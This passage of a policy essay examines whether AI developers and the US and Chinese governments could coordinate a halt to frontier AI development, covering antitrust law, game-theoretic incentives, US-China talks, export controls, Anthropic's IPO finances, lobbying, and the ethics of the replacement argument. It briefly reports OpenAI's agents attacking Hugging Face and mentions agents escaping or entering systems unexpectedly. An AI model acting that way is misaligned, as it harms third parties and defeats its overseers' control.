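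In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads as a request to let competing labs discuss joint limits. But no developer appears to have announced that it has submitted a draft pause agreement for review. Submitting one would cost almost nothing compared with a training run, and would show whether antitrust law is as serious an obstacle as the companies suggest.

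David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should "stop pretending" they need permission. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them that they were the frontier and could simply slow down. Antitrust law does let each of them slow down alone. But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two to "agree not to build it". The law restricts such agreements between leading competitors, and a post by a presidential adviser wouldn't protect the companies from a lawsuit.

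A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. As Felstead argues, companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Under Amodei's November outline, a regulator would block training, so the companies would not need to agree on anything. Antitrust law is a fair reason for companies not to sign a pact among themselves, but it doesn't support the claim that governments cannot impose a halt. Felstead cautions that nothing in June suggested that Congress was about to act.

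### Cheap promises

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. Suppose a joint halt would cost a developer $100 billion, and it sees a 1% chance of all its rivals agreeing. The promise then has an expected cost of $1 billion, and favourable publicity before a share offering might well be worth more than that. If the chance were 50%, the expected cost would be $50 billion, and few developers would make the promise unless they meant it. By this measure the offers in the record have a low expected cost, since most depend on every serious rival or more than one country taking part, or on verification systems that don't exist yet.

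Even a rival that only needs reassurance should give little weight to a developer's promise to stop until something enforces it. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to stop, because it gets 5.5 if the rival stops and loses 2.2 if the rival races. It would therefore promise to stop whether or not it intended to. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990.

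Some developers might also welcome a joint slowdown for commercial reasons. An analysis in Hindustan Times argued in September that Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic little, because its models were already intelligent enough for most business customers. It added that a pause could help Anthropic if it also held back the makers of cheaper open models. A company might therefore sign such an agreement to limit competition rather than because it feared a catastrophe.

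Developers would probably disagree over the terms of an agreement to stop or slow. A limit on how fast everyone improves preserves the leader's advantage, while a fixed ceiling lets followers catch up, as the 2023 letter's proposal would have done. A leader that argues for a fixed ceiling near its own current level is giving up a valuable advantage. Amodei's capability thresholds and Pachocki's limits could both serve as such a ceiling, but neither has said where the first threshold or limit should be.

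A promise would also be more informative if fewer parties had to accept it. None of the offers so far would take effect if only the other American developers stopped. By Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, the American developers could stop together for some months without losing it. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer to do so from a fixed date, with evaluators confirming that each company had stopped, and could ask the Justice Department to review the terms. Only a few companies would have to agree, so the company making the offer would have to take seriously the possibility of being held to it.

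## What the American and Chinese governments say and do

How long American developers could safely stop together depends on what China would do, and the American government says China would not pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

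Like Amodei's January argument, this combines the claim that China is trying to build the most capable AI as fast as it can with the claim that it would keep trying even if the United States stopped. Most of the public evidence is about the first claim, but people often cite it as if it proved the second.

### What China is building

China has a large AI industry, and its government wants it to grow. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*, an article in the state-run Global Times, puts the core industry at about $180 billion and more than 6,600 companies, and reports that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI. In its annual work report in March, the government called for faster adoption of AI agents. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a deeper commitment to "AI Plus", its policy of spreading AI through the economy.

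Chinese companies have also kept releasing products. In September, Alibaba launched a set of AI agent tools for phone makers, based on its Qwen models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Alibaba and Meta as established companies that now explicitly aim for superintelligence.

Alibaba's aim is better evidence of a race to the frontier than the state's industrial policy. A factory can install AI without anyone training a more capable model, so much of AI Plus could continue during a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing only if its main purpose in frontier development is to reach AGI before others do. They point out that countries can't race on GDP, because economic growth has no finishing line. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, though they acknowledged that some people did.

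China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese companies can buy under an American licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he said Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips and were probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and was determined to build it first, would presumably want every good chip it could get. The low orders look more like preparation for a long contest, or for Washington cutting off supplies. But Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and some may be buying smuggled chips, so they may want more computing power than their orders suggest.

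The most direct evidence that Beijing would refuse to slow down comes from its Foreign Ministry. Within days of Amodei's September essay, the ministry rejected American AI companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, citing Axios. But the ministry was replying to companies, and no government had made China an offer. Amodei's plan would also have kept American controls on chip sales to China, so Beijing had reason to dislike it even if it would have considered a halt on equal terms. The statement also did not come from Xi Jinping, who said in Washington the following week that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

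### The race as a fiction

Some researchers argue that the race began as a fiction, promoted mainly in the West. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called his paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says it is plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country secure a lasting global advantage, a view that is compatible with doubting that China is racing for it.

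Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief behind the race, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. The advocates they quote most often are Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, all of whom work in the United States. That fits the idea of a Western fiction, but the survey relies mostly on English-language documents, so it would find mostly Western advocates whatever Chinese officials believed. Andrea Miotti, one of the survey's authors, also founded ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned.

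Official documents are better evidence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both when describing who favours racing, but cite no equivalent from the Chinese state. A secret Chinese programme would leave no such document, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Still, on the published record, the American government has said more clearly than any other that it is racing to AGI.

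Where the idea of a race came from doesn't settle whether there is one now, just as Amodei's shares don't settle whether he is right. If Chinese officials read American strategy documents and concluded that the United States was seeking permanent dominance, they would have good reason to start racing, and the American claim of a race could have become true even though it was false at first. Evidence from 2025 that China was not racing is therefore weak evidence about whether it is racing in late 2026.

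### What Beijing says it wants

In public, the Chinese government favours international cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation to promote it. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* reports that on 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi again called for more dialogue and cooperation with the United States on AI, and objected to treating such matters as questions of security and politics. China and the Netherlands have also issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

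None of these statements was an offer to slow down. A country that is behind and wants better access to foreign chips would call for openness and cooperation whether or not it feared superintelligence. The statements make it less likely that Beijing would reject any agreement on principle, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

China's treatment of its own companies is more informative. Since August 2023, the government has required companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. It can therefore make developers wait, and could almost certainly order them to stop. But these rules mostly cover what the public sees and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a developer could comply fully while training a frontier model.

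### The talks since September

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks on AI in New York in September, as part of wider trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this a few days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

| Meeting in 2026 | What came out of it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Agreement to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for incidents | How either would work |
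| Washington summit, ending 25 September | Trump and Xi approved both | What counts as an incident, and who answers the hotline |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | By Bessent's account, agreement that humans must be involved in any military decision made with AI | Which decisions, how much involvement, and how anyone would check |

After the Washington summit, the two governments published almost identical descriptions of the dialogue, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The main difference is that the American version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

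The Shenzhen agreement is less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting mentioned it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's own account says the two countries should keep AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems. The same article notes that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new agreement covers far more military decisions, but no one has said how it would work.

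The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A preview by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three possible topics:

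- a shared scale for classifying AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance

The list did not include a halt. In an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. He did not suggest a halt either.

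The first two topics could still help with a halt. Most of the developers' conditional offers lacked a clear trigger, and an agreed definition of serious loss of control could supply one. Reporting rules would also require each government to find out what its own companies were doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If a government couldn't rely on its own companies to tell it that an agent had escaped, it would have little chance of assuring a rival that they had all stopped training.

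Specialists don't expect the talks to go much further soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results in September might be close to the most the relationship could allow because, he said, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower in that position may keep racing even when the leader is willing to stop. Both forecasts could well be right, but they take American policy as given, and that policy is part of why a treaty is unlikely.

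### Washington's own refusal

At the November summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

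Bessent has been more willing to see individual companies slow down. About two weeks after saying that America could not pause, he told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that AI labs could slow their work whenever they liked, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that any one company may slow down but the country must not stop. That position doesn't help a developer that would stop only if its rivals did, because the administration won't make the rivals stop too.

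The administration's main domestic measure is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. These measures might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. They cover how companies supervise their models, but none of the deadlines the White House announced is for a limit on what companies may train.

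Not all American politicians share the administration's position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a bill to do that would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The American government's refusal makes a coordinated halt unlikely whatever China would do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the United States will be willing to halt, and a 40% chance that China would agree to a verified halt if the United States were willing. The chance of a halt is then 2%, and it would rise only to 5% if China were certain to agree. With any numbers like these, a change of mind in the American government would matter much more than one in the Chinese government.

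The refusal also gives Beijing less reason to stop. In the earlier stag hunt, a player needed to be 82% sure that its rival would stop for stopping to be worthwhile. A Chinese official who had heard Bessent and Trump would have little reason to be that confident, and could justify continuing by saying that the Americans won't pause. The official would have better evidence for this than Bessent has for the same claim about China, because the American president and treasury secretary have more or less said so in public.

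Bessent could reply that refusing a halt does no harm if China would never have joined one, but he would need to show that China would have refused. He may also be bargaining, since a government that seems eager for a deal usually gets a worse one. If so, "we can't pause" is a negotiating position, and developers should not cite it as evidence that a halt is impossible.

### Export controls and the time they buy

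Export controls are meant to lengthen the American lead over China, and Amodei's January plan relied on using part of that lead to build more carefully. If the controls extended the lead from nine months to 18 and Chinese companies kept to their plans, American companies could jointly halt for twice as long before a Chinese company caught up.

Aschenbrenner had earlier proposed another use for the lead. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

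The time gained from the controls allows for more caution only if somebody uses it for that purpose. In November Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. On that view, the United States should keep its lead rather than give some of it up to be cautious. The developers' own slowdowns have reduced the lead by only a few weeks.

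A more serious objection is that the controls deepen the rivalry and so make an agreement less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a racing country does two main things: it refuses to slow down, and it tries to slow its competitors. Chinese officials could easily see the controls as an attempt to slow China, particularly if they had read what American advocates hope to do with a lead. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies might turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Few governments would agree to stay behind if they expected a rival to use its lead this way.

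The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and the low orders for H200s suggest that this is under way. They are not the only cause, since China was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its extra lead and much of its power over the supply chain, which would have helped inspectors enforce a halt. The controls also depend on allies. The foreign minister of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, has said that export controls are for the Netherlands to decide and that an American bill to tighten them should not pass.

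But rivals can reach agreements while such controls are in place. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, and the United States still signed the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles that Anthropic cites as a precedent. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. That is some evidence that controls don't prevent talks, though talks about a hotline require much less of Beijing than a halt would.

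Washington could use its export controls on chips to help bring about an agreement, by offering to sell China more chips in return for inspections and a limit on training runs. China might keep the chips and later abandon the limit, so a cautious government would ease the controls in stages and allow the new chips only in monitored data centres. If Washington never says what would lead it to lift the controls, Beijing will probably conclude that no concession would be enough.

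### Whether anyone has offered to stop

The published accounts of the 2026 talks contain no offer of a mutual halt from either government, and therefore no refusal. Either government may have made an offer privately, but neither has mentioned one. Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause is a prediction, and he has not claimed that they turned him down. The closest either head of state has come to a refusal is Trump's promise not to let anyone control or stifle the technology.

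Fairly little is known about China's intentions. Its government promotes AI throughout the economy, rejects American companies' calls to slow down, and has agreed to discuss the risks. Its leader says that humans must stay in control. China's conduct so far is a poor guide to whether it would stop if the United States did, because American companies were pressing ahead the whole time. A government determined to race whatever happened and one willing to stop only if the Americans did would both have behaved much as China has.

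The US government could test Bessent's claim further by making China a conditional offer with a date, inspections in both countries and a ceiling on training runs. If China refused reasonable terms, Bessent would have much better evidence than he has given so far.

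## What developers stand to gain and what their documents show

Developers' claims about rivals are untested, as is Bessent's prediction about China. When someone holds an untested belief, it is fair to ask what they would lose if it were false. Anthropic's potential losses can be described in unusual detail because a company that sells shares to the American public must publish its accounts, commitments and risks.

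### What Anthropic's owners have at stake

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising about $81 billion. Reports of the company's value that week ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because they used different share prices and counted different shares. The terms of the offering imply about $1.4 trillion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), or $1.5 trillion with employees' stock options and restricted shares included, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With those included, the first day's closing price of $97.17 gives the $1.75 trillion in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) gives only $1.3 trillion at the same price, so it presumably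 left out some classes of share.

Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 1.69 billion shares, worth roughly $20 billion for each founder at the offer price. They sold few shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts their sales at just over 23 million shares, which would have brought in about $1.9 billion. Mint cites an estimate that around 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested shares. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so a halt announced over the winter could cost them a lot of money before they could sell.

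KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, about $112 billion at the offer price. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Even if the founders honor them, each will still have about $4 billion. The pledges make simple greed a less convincing explanation for the founders' beliefs, but they don't remove the incentive to keep Anthropic valuable. A founder who expects the money to save lives may be even more reluctant to lose it than one who wants to spend it on luxuries, and will much more easily mistake that reluctance for conscience.

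Altman, by contrast, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. But the company depends on investors, who put in $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It filed confidentially for its own share offering in June, but Altman postponed it after the Hugging Face attack, probably until 2027. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives another reason for the delay, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both reasons could be true. OpenAI would also have struggled to get a good price for its shares just after its agents had attacked another company, so caution and self-interest both favored a delay.

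### What a halt would do to the accounts

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and some as late as 2045. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and nearly half the total by the end of 2030. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business.

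Anthropic's income depends on new models. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes the company's disclosure that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. The effect of a halt would depend on which developers stopped. If Anthropic stopped alone, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google. They would have nothing newer to buy if every developer stopped, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose most of its revenue within six months.

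A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after the offering, and at the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Suppose that revenue would halve every six months if Anthropic stopped alone, but stay level if everyone stopped. Suppose also that commitments cost $70 billion in the first year and $114 billion a year after that, which fits the published schedule. In billions of dollars:

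| Year of halt | Payments due | Revenue, Anthropic stops alone | Cash left | Revenue, everyone stops | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 44 | 204 | 81 | 241 |
| 2 | 114 | 11 | 101 | 81 | 208 |
| 3 | 114 | 3 | −10 | 81 | 175 |

The calculation leaves out salaries, other running costs and price cuts. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. On the other hand, Anthropic could cancel some contracts and rent out chips it no longer needed for training. The halving is an invented figure, but even under that harsh assumption, Anthropic could pay its committed computing bills for more than two years after stopping alone. A joint halt would be much easier to survive, provided it covered the makers of freely downloadable models. Those models are only about four months behind, and if their makers carried on,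 customers would soon have a cheaper product of the same quality.

Shareholders would do badly in either case, because they have paid for growth. The offer price valued Anthropic at more than 18 times its yearly sales. If a joint halt ended its growth and investors then paid five times sales, the company would be worth about $400 billion, and a founder's $20 billion stake would shrink to a little over $5 billion. So the financial motive to oppose a joint halt is strong, even though the company could probably survive one.

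### Who could make Anthropic continue

Investors have little formal power to punish Anthropic for halting frontier development. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders would keep their votes even after giving away 98% of their shares. Anthropic has also indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares in the foreseeable future, so it has less reason to please potential buyers.

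Investors can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to keep staff, who could earn more at a company that was still growing. Credit rating agencies already put Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade, and lenders would presumably charge more if the company gave up its main source of growth. Its suppliers would object too. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing power, so they could lose a big customer just as their stakes lost value. Musk's SpaceX would also suffer, since Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, a direct competitor, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, Hindustan Times reports.

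On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He said the offering made this easier. He has a point, because voting control and $230 billion in cash give him more freedom than almost any other chief executive has. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), distrusts the same arrangement because public shareholders have to rely on seven people always doing the right thing. It also means that Amodei cannot blame shareholders if Anthropic trains a model that it ought not to train.

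### What Altman and his colleagues wrote in private

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to "stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would give its technology to the world through a nonprofit but offer its staff start-up-style pay if it succeeded. The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

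This is good evidence that Altman is sincere. He was writing privately, years before OpenAI had investors or customers, so neither can have caused the belief. But the belief was convenient even then, and ambition can bias judgement just as money can. He wanted to start an AI project, gave no argument that AI could not be stopped, and used that conclusion in the next sentence to justify the project.

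Altman's conclusion has also stayed the same while the reason for it changed. In 2015 the rival was Google, and by 2025 OpenAI was warning the US government about China. This change is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. Someone committed to going ahead would always find a rival to cite, but a field this valuable will nearly always have a real one.

Other exhibits from the lawsuit show both fear and ambition. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He said he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, then warned that Musk's own terms could give Musk absolute control. The message is hard to dismiss as a show for the public, and it fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each developer thinks the danger comes mainly from the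 others.

Around the same time, Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers quoted the journal out of context. The line shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while he and his colleagues were deciding whether OpenAI should make a profit. It isn't evidence of whether he thought AI could be stopped, and wanting to get rich doesn't rule out also wanting to help the world.

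None of these exhibits shows a developer privately admitting that a halt was feasible while publicly denying it. This is only weak evidence in the developers' favour, because Musk sued over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers had no particular reason to search for what its leaders thought about stopping.

### The deck and the claim that others would follow

In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of an Anthropic investor presentation. The company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and build a model ten times more capable than any then available. It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

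Less than three years later, Amodei wrote that if one company held back, others would get there almost as quickly. Each statement suited its audience. Investors want to hear that a company will be impossible to catch, because it could then charge high prices for years. People asking a company to stop are more likely to give up if they hear that its competitors are close behind.

In 2023 Anthropic predicted that a small lead would eventually become permanent, perhaps once AI systems did much of the research. In January 2026 Amodei described companies that were still close together. These views are compatible, and someone who held both would have a very strong reason to race, since the winner of a close contest would never face a serious rival again.

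The deck does undermine the January argument in another way. If nobody could catch the leaders after 2026, a halt would need only their agreement. Two or three American companies could stop together without worrying about the companies behind them. If Anthropic believes its deck, it cannot consistently use the replacement argument against this kind of halt.

The prediction in the deck looks wrong so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were probably within a few months of one another in November, and makers of open models were not much further behind. Amodei may have changed his mind as this became clear. Because the statements were made nearly three years apart, they are a poor test of whether he tells different audiences different things. Comparing what Anthropic told investors and the public in the same year would be a better test.

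### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

In the prospectus, Anthropic gave investors much the same account of competition that Amodei had given the public in his essays. The company said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that it also said its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. When Anthropic disclosed the training delay, it warned about falling behind.

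But companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages and includes the extinction of humanity. A warning in such a list that rivals might overtake a company that slows down is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks this is likely.

The tone differs somewhat. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, with Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had cited the speed of that process as a reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks the process is both dangerous and unavoidable. The combination would be easier to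 believe if Anthropic had told investors what it would do if the process became too dangerous to continue.

A company's spending can be more revealing than its risk factors. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, but it acknowledged that this research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people. In a September blog post, it said that safety had received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development during a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI systems carried out. One week is a small sample, and much safety work needs little computing. Still, one might expect a company that had concluded it must build at the frontier to make AI safe to devote more than 6% of its research computing to safety.

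Anthropic also earns money from some of the competitors it worries about. It disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from companies using its products in violation of its policies. OnlyCFO attributes most of this to companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. If the percentages apply to the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months, that is about $2 billion. Anthropic says it wants to prevent this use, and disguised customers are hard to catch. But the sales help competitors stay close behind, and Amodei cites how close they are as a reason why stopping would be futile.

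### What the companies told governments

Amodei says so much money is at stake in AI that governments reject even modest restrictions, which he calls a trap. AI developers have spent some of that money on lobbying. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Although these sums are tiny beside the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, political influence costs much less than chips.

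In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws, citing competition with China.

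Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported SB 53, the milder bill that became law in California. It has consistently lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Those controls fit its stated concern about authoritarian power and also handicap several of its competitors.

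Larger sums go into elections. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Brockman was spending his own money, but he is OpenAI's president.

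OpenAI and its president therefore helped to create the political obstacles that developers cite. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because Meta, Nvidia and large investors were also lobbying against restrictions, and the Trump administration might have taken the same view without any of them. Anthropic is less responsible, since it lost several of these arguments. Its main contribution is probably the idea that China must not get ahead and that stopping is untenable. An official who hears this from the most safety-minded developer has little reason to explore a halt.

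### The ethics of "someone else will"

Developers also have a moral interest in believing that nobody can stop AI. People who think they may be helping to cause a catastrophe can live with that more easily if they believe it would happen anyway. This motive doesn't require owning shares. It should be strongest in people who are sincerely worried about the danger, whereas greed could lead someone to the same belief without any worry at all.

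The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that an equally competent person would take the job instead. The argument runs as follows:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
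2. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing just as well and just as soon.
3. So my doing it makes nothing worse.
4. So I do nothing wrong.

Glover took this seriously because he judged acts largely by their consequences. If the second premise is exactly true, and the act has no other effects, someone who shares his approach has trouble explaining what is wrong with the act. But he thought people were too quick to treat a small difference as none. Suppose a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has done anything that any villager could notice. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm.

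Frontier development resembles the beans more than the scientist's job, because a developer that stops is not replaced instantly by an identical one. As the earlier sections found, its stopping may gain a few weeks or months. If, for illustration, every extra year of preparation lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, six weeks would lower it by a little over a tenth of a point. In expectation, that would save about nine million of the eight billion people alive.

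The same arithmetic applies to the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, some 700,000 people would die because of a six-week delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, clearly takes this seriously. People can reasonably disagree about the estimates that determine which number is larger. But anyone making this comparison has accepted that stopping makes a difference, and is now arguing about whether a halt would be desirable instead of making the replacement argument.

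Many philosophers also reject the first premise. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose three developers are each about to build a lethal system that alone would be enough to cause a disaster. Each can truthfully say that the disaster would happen even if it didn't build its system. If that excused all three, they could kill everyone and none of them would have done wrong, which is very hard to accept.

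Developers often add that they would build AI more carefully than whoever replaced them. This can be a good justification, but it differs from the claim that development cannot be halted, because it depends on their making a difference. A safer company that takes a reckless company's place does some good, but one that joins the race and speeds everyone up may do harm even if it is the most careful in the field. Anthropic therefore needs to show that its influence on safety outweighs the acceleration that Amodei admits it causes.

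The replacement argument is strongest when the substitute is certain to appear, would be at least as dangerous and would arrive just as soon. It excuses only building, so a developer that builds because "someone else will" loses the excuse if it then lobbies to keep everyone free to build. The developer could still argue that the particular law was badly designed, or that AI's benefits justify the danger, but neither argument depends on whether someone else would replace it.

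### When slowing down is good business too

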